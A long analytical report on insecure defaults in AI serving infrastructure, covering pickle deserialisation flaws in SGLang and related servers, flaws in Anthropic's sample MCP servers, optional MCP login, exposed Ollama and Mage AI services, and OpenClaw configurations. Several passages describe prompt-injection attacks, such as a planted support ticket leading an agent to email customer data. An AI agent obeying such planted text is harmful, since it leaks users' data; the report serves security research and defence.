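Orca and CERT/CC spent five weeks trying to reach SGLang's maintainers, got no reply, and published on 12 March. A week later, a contributor to the project proposed a repair. The discussion under that proposal, *fix(security): replace unsafe pickle.loads with SafeUnpickler for CVE-2026-3989* (zwang86, 2026), suggests why the repair took so long. The first version kept pickle but blocked known dangerous commands. One reviewer worried about speed, and zwang86 found that the check added 300 to 500 nanoseconds per message, which is negligible compared with the time the model takes. Another reviewer pointed out that an attacker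 could get around any such list. zwang86 then withdrew the change for the two network flaws, leaving them for later, and kept it only for a script that reads crash files.

CERT/CC lists version 0.5.10 as addressing all three flaws. The change it links to fixed only the script, so any fixes for the network flaws in that version must have come from another change. In April, a developer noticed that a merge had silently removed the script fix from one branch of SGLang, though the main branch still had it.

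In May, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) described another pickle socket, which listened on every network by default. In July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) reported one more. Neither flaw had a patch, and the maintainers hadn't responded about either. By July they had begun moving to msgpack, and SGLang had a setting that turned pickle off for internal messages. Pickle was still the default, so deployers had to opt in to the safer format. The settings page for SGLang's later 1.0 release doesn't mention the setting, so it's unclear from that page whether the default has changed.

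NVIDIA has also had to deal with the problem again. The security company Corgea lists two later deserialisation flaws in TensorRT-LLM and a change that removed pickle from another part of the software.

### Why the fixes did not follow the copies

A developer who adapts a file from vLLM gets fast messaging, but the code is safe only if every machine on the network is trustworthy, and it doesn't check this. Ordinary tests won't reveal the risk because the code works equally well on a private network and on one that strangers can reach. Oligo Security thinks developers copied the code because AI projects compete on speed and routinely borrow components from each other, not because they were careless.

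The standard way to get repairs from another project is to use its code as a dependency, a package that the developer can update. A comment such as "Adapted from vLLM" in copied code only shows readers where to look for changes, and nobody gets a message when vLLM's maintainers publish a warning. Sarathi-Serve also has 68 forks that would each need the repair, as forks of sample servers for the Model Context Protocol do.

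Fixes can also spread by copying, if someone looks for them. Eleven months after NVIDIA's bulletin, a reviewer in the SGLang discussion suggested borrowing NVIDIA's method, in which the server creates a secret key at startup and gives it to the participating machines.

### Were the sockets only for private networks?

A reviewer of the SGLang repair approved it but doubted that the flaws were as serious as the reports suggested, because inference services usually run in data centres on private, guarded networks. This doubt has considerable support. NVIDIA describes its flaw as requiring local access to the server (GCVE, 2025). vLLM's flaw affects only models split across several machines, a setup the maintainers don't consider common, and an attacker would first have to take over the main machine or redirect its traffic. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-60455 Detail*, Modular's flaw affects only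 deployments that use an experimental feature.

But the software often didn't enforce the network privacy it relied on. SGLang's image component ignored the setting that could have restricted it. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-42* (2025) records a separate vLLM flaw in which pickle sockets listened on all network interfaces when deployers used the Mooncake add-on. A private network can also contain a compromised machine. The vLLM maintainers warn that an attacker who controls the main machine could use the flaw to take over the rest.

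A safer default was available without removing pickle. CERT/CC wrote a patch for SGLang's image component that made the socket accept connections only from its own machine unless the deployer chose another address. Orca Security judged that this alone would stop attacks from elsewhere on the network. Deployers using several machines would have had to enter an address, and so at least decide who could connect.

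The number of deployers who left these sockets open is unknown. Oligo Security searched the internet for the bytes that begin every ZeroMQ connection and found thousands of exposed sockets. Some clearly belonged to working inference servers, so not all of these servers are on private networks. But the bytes don't show whether the program behind a socket uses pickle or whether its owner has installed a fix, and Oligo gives no count of vulnerable servers. SGLang's project page lists xAI, LinkedIn and Oracle Cloud among its adopters, so a flaw in SGLang could have wide effects, but the list doesn't show how those companies set up their networks.

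Oligo demonstrated attacks on TensorRT-LLM and Modular's server in its own tests, but there is no evidence of real attacks so far. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of the Llama Stack and Modular flaws, though it made each assessment within about a day of the flaw's public record appearing, too early to rule out later attacks. Orca had seen no attacks using the SGLang flaws when it published in March 2026.

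## The Model Context Protocol: sample servers and optional login

Most of the code that spread the ZeroMQ flaw came from working products. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the copied code includes samples that Anthropic published as teaching examples for developers. Security researchers found flaws in three of these samples, and Anthropic archived two of them without releasing repaired versions.

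Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to tools and data, in November 2024. OpenAI adopted it four months later, and Anthropic donated it to the Linux Foundation in December 2025, according to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*. The MCP project announced that by July 2026 developers were downloading the official MCP software kits nearly half a billion times a month.

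### How MCP clients and servers work

Suppose a company wants its support assistant to look up orders. The assistant is an application that contains an MCP client. The client connects to an MCP server, a small program that can query the company's order database, and requests a list of its tools. When a customer asks about a late parcel, the model chooses the query tool and writes a query. The client passes this to the server, which runs it and returns the result for the model to read.

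A local server runs on the same machine as the client. The client starts it like any other program and exchanges text with it over standard input and output (stdio). A remote server runs elsewhere, and clients reach it over the web. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the project, MCP's designers originally had in mind one application, such as Claude Desktop, connecting to a local server.

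An MCP server has to check requests as carefully as a website checks what visitors type, because a request from the model may come from an attacker. In *prompt injection*, an attacker puts instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or a support ticket, and the model follows them.

### Three sample servers from Anthropic

Anthropic's SQLite server lets a model read and write a small database. The server inserted text from requests directly into database commands, which left it open to SQL injection, the flaw that Unruh and colleagues found in PHP tutorials. Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* uses an invented example to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit this. The attacker uses a customer support ticket to plant instructions in the database, and an AI agent that later reads the ticket emails the attacker a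 file of customer data.

Trend Micro reported the flaw on 11 June 2025. Anthropic had archived the repository on 29 May, by which time people had forked or copied it more than 5,000 times. Anthropic replied that a flaw in an archived demonstration was out of scope. It planned no patch, so Trend Micro published instructions for developers to fix their own copies.

The Postgres server's flaw was in the guardrail that was meant to make database access read-only, so that a deployer could let a model answer questions about customer records without the risk of it changing them. The server put each query inside a database transaction that forbids changes, but it accepted several commands in one request, so a request could end the transaction early and then alter or delete data. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) records that a researcher reported the flaw in November 2024,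 eight days after the server's release, and that Datadog reported it again on 1 April 2025 and supplied a fix. On 9 April Datadog sent the same fix to Zed Industries, a software company with its own fork of the server, and Zed released a fixed version that day.

Anthropic fixed the flaw in the server's source code on 29 May, but archived the server the same day and never released the fixed version to npm or Docker Hub, the public registries people install it from. The server was officially deprecated on 10 July. In August, people were still downloading the flawed version about 21,000 times a week from npm and 1,000 times a week from Docker Hub.

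In this case the fork was safer than the original, and deployers who installed Anthropic's official package kept the flaw.

The third sample connects a model to Git, the tool programmers use to track changes to code. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes three flaws. The server could create a repository anywhere on the machine, it could work outside the one repository a deployer had restricted it to, and it passed some text to Git unchecked, which allowed an attacker to overwrite files. An attacker only needed to get the model to read malicious text. The attacker could also run code on the machine, but only if the deployer had installed a second MCP server that could write files.

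Cyata, a security company, reported the flaws in June 2025. Anthropic accepted the reports in September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Bugs Found in Official Anthropic Git MCP Server*, and released the fix on 17 December. The fix removed the tool for creating repositories and added checks to the other tools. Until then, deployers could set the server to use only a single repository, but this setting didn't work because the server didn't check that later requests stayed inside that repository, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025).

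### "Not for production" and 21,000 downloads a week

Trend Micro acknowledges that Anthropic clearly presented the SQLite server as a reference implementation that was not meant for production use. A company that connected it to customer data anyway bears part of the responsibility. But Anthropic distributed some of its samples as finished packages, which work just as well in a product as in a demonstration. The Model Context Protocol project's documentation shows how to run the reference servers with one command.

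Some of the early descriptions were also more encouraging than the label. The introduction in one old fork of the Model Context Protocol repository describes the samples as a way to give models "secure, controlled access to tools and data sources". Another fork still lists the Postgres server as read-only. Shahar Tal, Cyata's chief executive, called the Git server "the one developers are expected to copy" in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s official Git MCP server hit by chained flaws* (2026). Cyata sells security for AI agents, but his remark is fair because the server came from the organisation that created the standard.

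The download figures suggest that the label and the deprecation did not stop people from installing the Postgres server, but they don't show how many people used it in production. Automated test systems and repeated installations on one machine add to npm's count, and the label permits trying out a sample. Still, more than a month after the deprecation, the package had 21,000 downloads a week, which probably weren't all from people experimenting. Old configuration files and tutorials that name the package may account for many of them.

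The 5,000 forks are even weaker evidence of use. The old forks list the SQLite server alongside servers for Slack, Google Maps and many other services, so someone who wanted the Slack server would have copied the SQLite one too, perhaps without running it. The fork count also leaves out anyone who installed the SQLite server as a package. It therefore can't establish Trend Micro's conclusion that the unpatched code is inside thousands of agents, many of them probably in production.

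To estimate the risk, researchers would need to know how many machines run each version of each server, whether text from strangers reaches the server, what its database account is allowed to do, and which other tools the same model can use. An internet scan like the one Oligo Security ran for ZeroMQ sockets would miss local servers, because they don't listen on the network. Companies' software inventories of employee machines would be a better source. Neither Trend Micro nor Datadog provides this data or reports an attack on a real deployer through these servers.

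The Model Context Protocol project advises deployers to specify an exact version of a server and to update it when a security fix appears. Specifying a version protects them from a bad new release, but a company that specified a November 2025 version of the Git server still has the three flaws unless someone has since changed the version number.

### Login is optional in the standard

A developer can follow MCP correctly and still build a remote server that anyone can use. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the version of the standard released on 28 July 2026, makes authorization "OPTIONAL". Authorization is how a server checks that a client has permission to use it, usually after a person has logged in. Servers reached over the web "SHOULD" follow the authorization rules. In technical standards, "SHOULD" means a recommendation that allows exceptions. Local servers should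 not follow these rules, and should take any passwords or keys they need from the machine's own settings.

Leaving out the login is reasonable for a local server, since it communicates only with the program that started it. If a developer moves the same server to the web without adding a login, anyone who finds its address can use its tools.

The July 2026 version tightened the rules for servers with a login. Clients must check the login service's identity if the service's response includes that identity, and must not reuse credentials from one login service with another. The standard also discourages an older way for clients to register, according to the Model Context Protocol project's list of changes. None of these changes requires a server to have a login. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, described the July version as still current in September.

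A mandatory login would add work for developers, who already spend most of their integration time on authorization, according to the Model Context Protocol project. That burden is also a reason to expect many of them to skip the login when the standard makes it optional.

Microsoft reported in May 2026 that 15% of remote MCP servers were "severely insecure", allowing people without a login to reach sensitive internal data and operations. Some of the servers it saw without a login were connected to ticketing systems, personnel systems and private code. Many servers also act with their own permissions instead of those of the person asking, so someone without a login gets whatever access the server has.

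The 15% comes from Microsoft's cloud security product, so it describes real deployments, not just published code. But Microsoft doesn't state how many servers it counted, and its customers may not be typical. It also doesn't report how many deployers had decided against a login and how many had never considered one. The same post describes several other AI services that install without a login.

Akamai, a company that sells web security, reviewed about 300 official MCP servers, which companies and projects publish for their own products. Security varied from server to server because the standard leaves so much to the developer, though Akamai's researchers had expected a basic level in all of them. They published flaws in three. The server for Apache Pinot, an analytics database, accepted connections from every network and required no login when a deployer made it available over the web. Two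 weeks after Akamai got in touch, the server's developer, StarTree, added an optional login, which deployers still have to turn on. Alibaba declined to fix a server that reveals a database's structure without requiring a login. Apache fixed the third, the server for its Doris database, in about a month.

### The dispute over how local servers start

A client starts a local server with a command that it normally reads from a configuration file. MCP's official software kits run whatever command they receive. *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, published in April 2026 by OX Security, which sells tools for securing software, called this a "critical, systemic vulnerability."

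OX Security objects that the kit runs the command before finding out whether it starts an MCP server. If it doesn't, the client gets an error, but only after the command has run. A web application that lets users add their own MCP servers may therefore let them run any program on the company's machine. OX ran commands this way on six live platforms. Three of the ten affected products it lists had patches at publication. LangChain and FastMCP, two popular libraries for building AI applications, pass commands to the official code unchanged, so OX thinks they inherited the flaw from Anthropic.

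Anthropic considers the behaviour intended. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a critical blog post whose author promotes a competing product, Anthropic told OX that the behaviour was "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and that it believed the design was "a secure default". VentureBeat considers only the word "expected" to be on the record from Anthropic, which did not answer its request for comment.

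The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* takes a similar position. A malicious local server can already run any code, because somebody chose to run it, and the policy warns that the local connection "is not a sandbox". VentureBeat explains Anthropic's reasoning that starting programs is the purpose of this part of MCP, that anyone who can edit the configuration file is presumably allowed to run commands on that machine, and that restricting the commands would either break the feature or move the danger into the program the command starts.

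That argument is convincing for a programmer's own laptop, where the person editing the file could just as easily type the command into a terminal, but it is much weaker for a web application. LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI applications, was designed for local use, but OX found 915 copies reachable from the internet. Anyone who opened one could change its MCP settings without logging in. LangFlow's developers, not Anthropic, were responsible for the missing login requirement. But the official code included no warning that passing a user's text to it was dangerous, and OX found the same mistake in too many separate products for individual carelessness to fully explain it.

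OX Security suggested two main remedies. One was a list of commands that the developer approves in advance. The other was a setting, named to make the danger obvious, that a developer would have to turn on before the kit would run arbitrary commands.

OX's own tests raise doubts about relying on lists of allowed commands. Flowise, another tool for building AI applications, already had such a list, but OX got around it in one step because one of the approved programs could run other commands. The setting is the better idea because it would make the risky behaviour opt-in and give code reviewers a word to search for. But it would not protect an application whose developer turned it on to let users add servers, and if tutorials included it, developers would copy it.

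Anthropic adopted neither. Nine days after OX first contacted it in January 2026, the company added a note to its security guidance advising caution with local connections. OX's researchers told VentureBeat that the note "didn't fix anything". Other companies also placed the responsibility on developers or users. According to flyingpenguin, LangChain replied that the author of each application must check untrusted input, and Cursor, which makes a coding tool, said that its users have to accept a configuration change before it takes effect.

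The MCP project had already made one control mandatory. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025), a proposal that is now final, requires any client offering one-click installation to show the user the exact command, warn that it may be dangerous and wait for approval. This helps people who install a server on their own computer, although Delimarsky accepts that some will approve a malicious command anyway. It doesn't address web applications like LangFlow, where the person approving the command could be the attacker, or the MCP entries that coding agents read from shared configuration files.

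The largest numbers in this dispute are the least reliable. OX found about 7,000 publicly reachable servers with the local connection active and extrapolated to "up to" 200,000 vulnerable copies in total. *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, published in bdtechtalks, misreports this as more than 200,000 *public* servers. Not all of the 7,000 are proven to be vulnerable, because an active local connection doesn't show that a stranger can choose which command runs. OX also ran commands on six platforms, which is much stronger evidence.

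### Flaws and signs of AI-written code in 19,000 repositories

For *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser of Trend Micro searched more than 19,000 public repositories of MCP servers for flaws. An AI agent based on Google's Gemini flagged 17,558 possible flaws, and a second pass with the same model left just over 15,000. The researchers picked 2,287 of these at random and had an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 check them. They reviewed the 438 that it kept by hand and found that 93, in 68 repositories, were exploitable.

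SQL injection was the most common type, at 26% of the confirmed flaws. So the mistake in Anthropic's SQLite server is common in other MCP servers, though the researchers didn't investigate whether any developer had copied it from that server. They did not count a missing login as a flaw, because most MCP servers don't have one, so their figures leave out the problem behind Microsoft's 15%.

They estimate that between 600 and 1,650 of the repositories, or 3.1% to 8.6%, contain an exploitable flaw. The calculation mixes units by applying a percentage of flagged flaws to the number of repositories. The 93 confirmed cases are 4.1% of the flagged flaws in the sample. Applying that percentage to the 15,000 flagged flaws gives roughly 600 real ones, in fewer than 600 repositories because some contain several. The true number could be higher, since nobody reviewed the 1,849 cases that the Claude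 agent rejected.

The study's most striking figure is that 42.6% of the repositories with confirmed flaws showed signs of AI-written code. This is informative only in comparison with the base rate, the share of *all* the repositories that show the same signs. Oliveira and Fiser put that at "at least 20%", based on features they consider typical of AI-written code. How common these features are depends heavily on which one is counted:

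| Feature of the code | Share of all repositories |
|---|---|
| More than ten error-handling blocks in one file | 8.3% |
| More than five such blocks in one file | About 19% |
| Emoji in the source code | 19.3% |
| Decorative boxes drawn with text characters | 23.6% |
| Lines that load a library the code never uses | 50.3% |

If the base rate is 20%, a repository with signs of AI-written code is about three times as likely to have a confirmed flaw as one without them. If the base rate is 50%, it is about a quarter less likely to have one. The two groups are equally likely to have a flaw at a base rate of 42.6%, which "at least 20%" doesn't rule out. Oliveira and Fiser do not state which combination of features produced the 42.6%, so nobody can calculate the matching base rate from their report. With only 68 repositories in the sample, chance alone could also move the 42.6% to between about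 31% and 54%.

The study's other evidence points the opposite way. GitHub's records show activity by AI coding bots in 8.3% of all the repositories but only 3% of those with confirmed flaws. That 3% is two repositories, so this difference could also be due to chance, and developers often use AI without leaving a trace in those records.

Project size could also explain part of the 42.6%. A larger repository is more likely to contain both an emoji and a security flaw, whoever wrote it. To find out whether AI-written servers are less safe, researchers would have to apply one definition of AI-written code to all 19,000 repositories and compare projects of similar size.

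## AI services that install without a login

Many AI services besides MCP servers install without a login, including tools for running models, building agents and processing data. Some are reachable from the internet as soon as the deployer installs them, while others become reachable only after the deployer changes a setting.

### Address, login and privileges

How much harm a stranger can do depends on three settings. The *listening address* determines who can reach the service. A service that listens on 127.0.0.1 (localhost) accepts connections only from the same machine. A service that listens on 0.0.0.0 accepts them from every network the machine is attached to, which on a cloud server may include the internet. The *login* setting determines whether people who reach the service must sign in before using it. The service's *privileges* determine what they can do with it, such as reading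 files, running commands or spending the deployer's money on a paid model.

A *misconfiguration* is a setting that leaves a system open to harm, as opposed to a coding error. In its May 2026 post covering MCP servers, Microsoft uses *exploitable misconfiguration* for a service that is open to the internet and has a missing or weak login. Based on its cloud security data, Microsoft attributes more than half of the attacks that exploit cloud workloads to misconfigurations, though that figure covers all kinds of software.

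Microsoft's examples run on Kubernetes, which runs programs across a group of machines called a cluster. Deployers often install programs on Kubernetes from a *Helm chart*, a set of templates with a file of default values. A single command fills in the templates and starts the program, using the default values unless the deployer edits them first. One value typically determines whether the program gets an address inside the cluster or a public one from the cloud provider.

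| Service, as installed | Open to the internet | Login | What a stranger who reached it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mage AI, from its Helm chart, before September 2025 | Yes | None | Run commands with almost full control of the cluster |
| kagent, from its Helm chart | No | None | Have an AI agent start programs with high privileges |
| AutoGen Studio | No | None unless the deployer turns it on | Alter agents and take the keys to paid AI services |

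kagent is an open-source framework for running AI agents on Kubernetes. One of its agents helps to administer the cluster, so an attacker who could reach it would only have to ask for what they wanted. AutoGen Studio is Microsoft's own tool for building teams of agents. It has an opt-in login, but Microsoft's *Experimental Features* warns that the login is experimental and may change. A deployer could easily read that as advice not to rely on it. With both tools, someone has to make the service public before the missing login exposes it to the internet.

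### Mage AI's public template

Mage AI is an open-source tool for building and scheduling data and AI pipelines. Deployers who installed it from the official chart with default values got a public web page with no login. Visitors could run commands on the server through an account with almost full control of the cluster. Microsoft found such installations in real use and saw attackers exploiting them, but doesn't report how many.

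Yap and Radzali (2025) write in *Mage AI Mage AI Framwork 0.9.75 Insecure Default Initialization of Resource* that they reported the missing login to Mage on 6 May 2024 and recommended turning the login on by default. They say that Mage did not accept it as a vulnerability, despite evidence that it affected real installations, so they published their findings in February 2025. NVD's *CVE-2025-2129 Detail* lists the flaw as disputed and difficult to exploit, and states that its "real existence" is still doubted. Microsoft's report of actual attacks contradicts this. A security team that prioritized fixes by the NVD record could reasonably have left this one until later.

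Mage turned on login by default in version 0.9.78, released on 18 September 2025, more than 16 months after the first report. Mage AI's *OSS changelog* (2025) lists the change after fixes to data tables and file synchronisation, and describes the new default as a safer baseline "without burying the release in security-only language". Someone skimming it could miss that their existing installation might be open to anyone.

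The new default doesn't protect installations that nobody has updated. Aikido (2025), a security company's vulnerability listing, identifies versions 0.7.90 to 0.9.77 as affected and advises deployers to upgrade or turn on the login themselves. There seems to be no public count of deployers who have done either.

New installations aren't fully protected either. In June 2026, the default service type in Mage AI's *Helm* guide was still one that requests a public address, so the login may be the only protection a new cloud installation has against access from the internet. Mage AI's *Require user authentication* explains that the software creates an owner account when it first starts, and publishes the default credentials for it. If a deployer doesn't change them, anyone who reads the documentation can log in. In January 2026 the page still called the login optional, so its account of the credentials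 may be out of date too.

### How common such templates are

A year before the Mage AI report, Katchinskiy and Weizman (2025), in *The Risk of Default Configuration*, looked for the same problem in other Kubernetes software. They searched GitHub for configuration files that request a public address, sorted the results by popularity and installed the applications in a test environment. Most had at least basic password protection. A small group had no login or used a preset username and password. The study, also from Microsoft, doesn't report how many applications it tested, and it searched only for files that make a service public, so it can't show how common unsafe charts are overall.

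The analytics database Apache Pinot was in the worst group. Its chart made the main components public without a login, so anyone could query the stored data. Microsoft identified several incidents in which attackers did so. Pinot's documentation described this as a reference setup that deployers might want to modify, but didn't mention that it was insecure. Meshery, a tool for managing clusters, had a login, but anyone could create an account and then start programs on the cluster.

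A vendor's safe default doesn't protect people who start from someone else's template. The official chart for Selenium Grid, which automates website testing, kept it off the internet, but several widely referenced GitHub projects included their own configurations that exposed it. Attackers have repeatedly targeted Selenium Grid installations that have no login.

### Where Ollama listens

Ollama is a free program that downloads AI models and runs them on the user's own machine. Its local server doesn't require a login. According to Ollama's documentation, the server listens on 127.0.0.1 by default, so only programs on the same machine can use it. To let other machines connect directly, the user has to change the `OLLAMA_HOST` setting.

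The documentation makes this change easy to copy. Its instructions for changing settings on Mac and Linux use `OLLAMA_HOST` as the example, set it to 0.0.0.0, and include no security warning.

Ollama's container image works differently. A container packages a program with everything it needs and runs it in isolation from the rest of the machine. Inside a container, 127.0.0.1 means the container itself, so a server listening only there couldn't receive requests from outside. One of the documentation's commands for Docker, the most common container software, connects a port on the machine to Ollama's port without setting a listening address. For that to work, the image must already listen on the container's other addresses. Docker normally opens such a port on all of the machine's own addresses too, so a deployer who runs the command on a cloud server without a firewall can make Ollama public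 without typing 0.0.0.0.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes exposure as the result of a single configuration change, which is accurate for a laptop but overlooks containers. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) states that most people run Ollama through Docker with default settings, but gives no figures. None of the scans distinguishes deployers who opened Ollama deliberately from those who did so by following a container command, so the number in each group is unknown.

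Users have been asking for a built-in login in Ollama since October 2023. When a contributor submitted working code for one in September 2024, Ollama's founder turned it down and suggested using a proxy, a separate program that receives each request first and can require a password. LeakIX, which runs a search engine for exposed services, says of this advice that "nobody does it", but its scan can't show that because it counts only servers without a login and leaves out those with a password-protected proxy. A deployer who copies the sample proxy configuration in Ollama's documentation still has no login, because it forwards requests without asking for a password.

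Without a login, strangers can use the owner's computing power and change the server. Insecure Stack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* describes a test in which the author deleted a model from their own Ollama server without a password, and notes that a stranger could also create models with instructions of their choosing. LeakIX adds that anyone who can reach an unprotected server will be able to exploit any future flaw in Ollama. About 1,000 of the servers it found still ran versions with a known flaw that lets an attacker take control.

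### Why the counts of Ollama servers differ

An *exposed instance* is a running copy of a service that anyone on the internet can reach. Published counts of exposed Ollama instances range from about 1,100 to 175,000, largely because they measure different things. Marr reports in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* that the security company Intruder surveyed servers by sending them a test message to see whether they would answer without a login.

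| Source | Period | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS, with Censys | 293 days | Every reachable server seen at least once | 175,108 |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | Servers reachable without a login at the time | 12,269 |
| Insecure Stack | April 2026 | Servers listed by Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices | Over 25,000 |
| Marr | Published in 2026 | Servers that answered a test message, out of more than 5,200 | 1,652 |

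SentinelLABS's total includes every server it saw over nearly ten months. It saw 36% of them only once. About 23,000 servers, or 13%, were seen more than 100 times and accounted for three-quarters of the observations. If the scan identified servers by internet address, as scans usually do, it would count a home machine again each time its address changed. The 23,000 figure is a better guide to how many servers a stranger could reach on a given day, and it is much closer to LeakIX's total.

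Intruder searched for web addresses beginning with words such as "ai" or "llm" rather than trying to cover the whole internet, so its sample favours organisations that give their servers names. It then sent the word "Hello" to the Ollama servers that listed a model, and 31% answered, according to a version of the survey that The Hacker News carried in May 2026. The other 69% did not necessarily require a login. They had already listed their models without one, and some may have failed to answer because they were overloaded or couldn't load the model.

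The samples behind the 31% and Cisco's figure of 18% from September 2025 were too different to support Marr's conclusion that the problem is growing. Insecure Stack's comparison looks stronger because it repeated Cisco's Shodan search seven months later. Cisco had found 1,139 servers, and the repeat found 22 times as many. Insecure Stack acknowledges that Shodan had become better at recognising Ollama but doubts that this explains the whole increase. SentinelLABS's scans through most of 2025 found a stable core of about 23,000 servers, so Cisco's search had probably missed most of the servers that were already there.

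Not all of these servers belong to companies. SentinelLABS traced 56% of the servers it found to telecom networks of the kind that serve homes and offices. LeakIX says its results "aren't hobbyist setups on home networks", but the four hosting companies it names account for only a third of them. SentinelLABS also found that 48% of servers advertised "tool calling", and treats this as a sign that they can act on other systems. The label means that a model supports tools, whether or not anyone has connected one.

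Insecure Stack found a model loaded in memory on 8–12% of the 254 European servers it sampled. That figure understates the servers' use, because Ollama unloads a model after five idle minutes by default.

Other services in Intruder's survey were much less likely to be open. Only 24 of more than 12,000 copies (about 0.2%) of Open WebUI, a chat interface, lacked a login. So did 92 of more than 2,650 copies of Flowise (3.5%) and 25 of more than 300 copies of Langflow (8%), both agent-building tools. Open WebUI's built-in login probably explains much of the gap between it and Ollama, but a chat page is also meant for several people to visit, so its deployers have more reason to think about access.

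If people have downloaded Ollama millions of times, as LeakIX says, the exposed servers are still a small minority. Downloads overstate the number of users, but not by enough to change that. Most people seem to keep Ollama off the internet, partly because of the default address on laptops.

### PraisonAI and the four-hour probe

PraisonAI is an open-source framework for coordinating several AI agents. *CVE-2026-44338*, Clark's (2026) report for the security company Sysdig, explains that PraisonAI's older server had the login switched off in the source code. Anyone who could reach the server could list its agents and start whatever task the deployer had set up, at the deployer's expense. The server ignored the text of the attacker's message, so the attacker could not choose a new task, but starting the existing one could still do damage if it sent emails or changed files.

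PraisonAI's sample deployment file set the server to listen on all network interfaces (0.0.0.0) with the login off, and the configuration it generated included no warning. A newer server in the same project listens only on the local machine by default and lets deployers set a key.

GitHub published a security advisory about the flaw on 11 May 2026. A request targeting the flaw arrived 3 hours and 44 minutes later at one of the internet-facing systems that Sysdig runs to record attacks. Clark calls this rapid exploitation, but the scanner only asked for the list of agents and never tried to start a task. It was checking which servers were open, probably so that someone could return to them later.

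Sysdig may also have started timing too late. GCVE (2026) includes an assessment by the US agency CISA, dated 8 May, that already noted that a demonstration of the attack existed. This was three days before the advisory, so the scanner's operator may have had days to prepare. GCVE has listed the flaw as exploited since 14 May. Even if attackers needed three days instead of four hours, many deployers would not have updated by then, so a fix released with the announcement comes too late for some of them.

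### Tools made for local experiments

Defenders of these defaults often argue that the tools were made for experiments on the user's own machine, where a password is a nuisance. This is a good argument for Ollama on a laptop, since anyone who can send it a request is already using the laptop. It also holds to some extent for AutoGen Studio, which is private unless someone makes it public.

Mage AI's guide explains how to install the chart on a laptop and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, with the same default values. Those defaults request a public address, which usually has no effect outside the machine on a laptop but puts the service on the internet in the cloud. The vendor knew that people would use the chart in both places, but chose a default that was safe only on a laptop.

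Some vendors no longer exempt local use from login requirements. Kestra's *Basic Authentication Is Now Mandatory for All OSS Instances* announces that everyone who runs the open-source version of its workflow tool must log in, even on their own computer. Users can choose their own username and password on a setup page, which avoids relying on published credentials like those in Mage's documentation.

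A less strict rule would require a login only when a service listens beyond its own machine, similar to how the database Redis began refusing outside connections by default. With Ollama on a laptop, local users wouldn't need a password, but opening the server to other machines would require one. The rule would be harder to apply to the container image, which has to listen beyond the container even when the only user is on the same computer. Ollama can't distinguish that user's container from one on a public server, so it would have to require a password for both or neither.

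## OpenClaw: what users' configurations and community templates switch on

OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people install on their own computer or a rented server, already follows the less strict rule by refusing connections from other machines unless its owner has set up a login. The owner sends requests through a chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram, and OpenClaw can run commands, use a web browser and edit files to carry them out. Some owners publish their configuration files, which show which safety controls they have set.

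### Login, command limits and sandbox

OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, connects the model to chat apps and tools. The gateway login controls who can use the agent through its control panel, and it usually requires a token (a long random password). Command limits determine whether the agent may run any command on the machine, only those on a list, or none. A related setting determines whether OpenClaw asks the owner about commands that aren't on the list. The sandbox is an isolated environment, normally a Docker container, that keeps the agent's commands and file changes away from the rest of the machine.

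A login keeps strangers from using the agent, but it can't stop prompt injection, because the agent reads the attacker's text while working for its owner. Command limits and the sandbox reduce the damage the agent can do if an injection succeeds.

### What the public files contained

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collected every copy of `openclaw.json`, OpenClaw's main configuration file, that was publicly indexed on GitHub on 27 April 2026. The 104 files came from 88 repositories and included 49 templates, 36 backups of settings that people had used, and 14 files from active deployments. Removing duplicates and unreadable files left 82.

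| Type of file | Number | Gateway login | Command limits | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User backups | 36 | 29 (81%) | 0 | 0 |
| Active deployments | 14 | 2 (14%) | 0 | 0 |
| Community Docker templates | 7 | 6 (86%) | 1 (14%) | 0 |
| All files they could read | 82 | 51 (62%) | 3 (4%) | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that owners are protecting the wrong boundary. They say the 29 owners with a login had "demonstrably attended to security" but let the agent do anything once someone logged in. This assumes that those owners chose to have a login.

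The sample is also small and far from random. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active instances in April, according to project data that Zhang and colleagues cite, and few owners post their settings on GitHub. Those who do may be more experienced than most, or more careless about publishing private files. The researchers calculate that the true share of backups with command limits could be as high as 9.7%, but that margin accounts only for chance, not for how the files were selected.

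### The setup program writes the login

According to the setup guide for version 2026.3.2, OpenClaw's QuickStart setup generates a token by default, even for a gateway that only the same machine can reach. An owner who accepted every suggestion would therefore have a login without deciding to add one.

By then, the software also added a token if the owner skipped the setup program. Before version 2026.2.19, a gateway with no login setting ran without a login, though it accepted connections only from its own machine. The code change in OpenClaw's *Security* made the gateway create a token at startup and save it in the configuration, which became the default in version 2026.2.19, according to the release notes from OpenClaw (2026). Owners can still turn the login off for local connections, but only by setting the mode to "none" themselves, because the setup program doesn't offer that choice.

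The 81% is therefore probably in large part a default effect, like the high participation among employees whose company enrolled them automatically. The survey can't show how large the effect is, because it has no comparison group of owners whose setup left the login out. Examining the tokens might help measure it, since software-generated tokens should look different from ones people made up.

The low figure for active deployments is just as hard to interpret. The survey looked for the setting that names the login mode, but OpenClaw also requires a login if it finds a token or password with no mode specified, and it can read the token from outside the configuration file. Some of the 12 deployments that seemed to have no login may therefore have required one, because their owners followed good practice and kept the password out of a public file.

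### What a missing entry means

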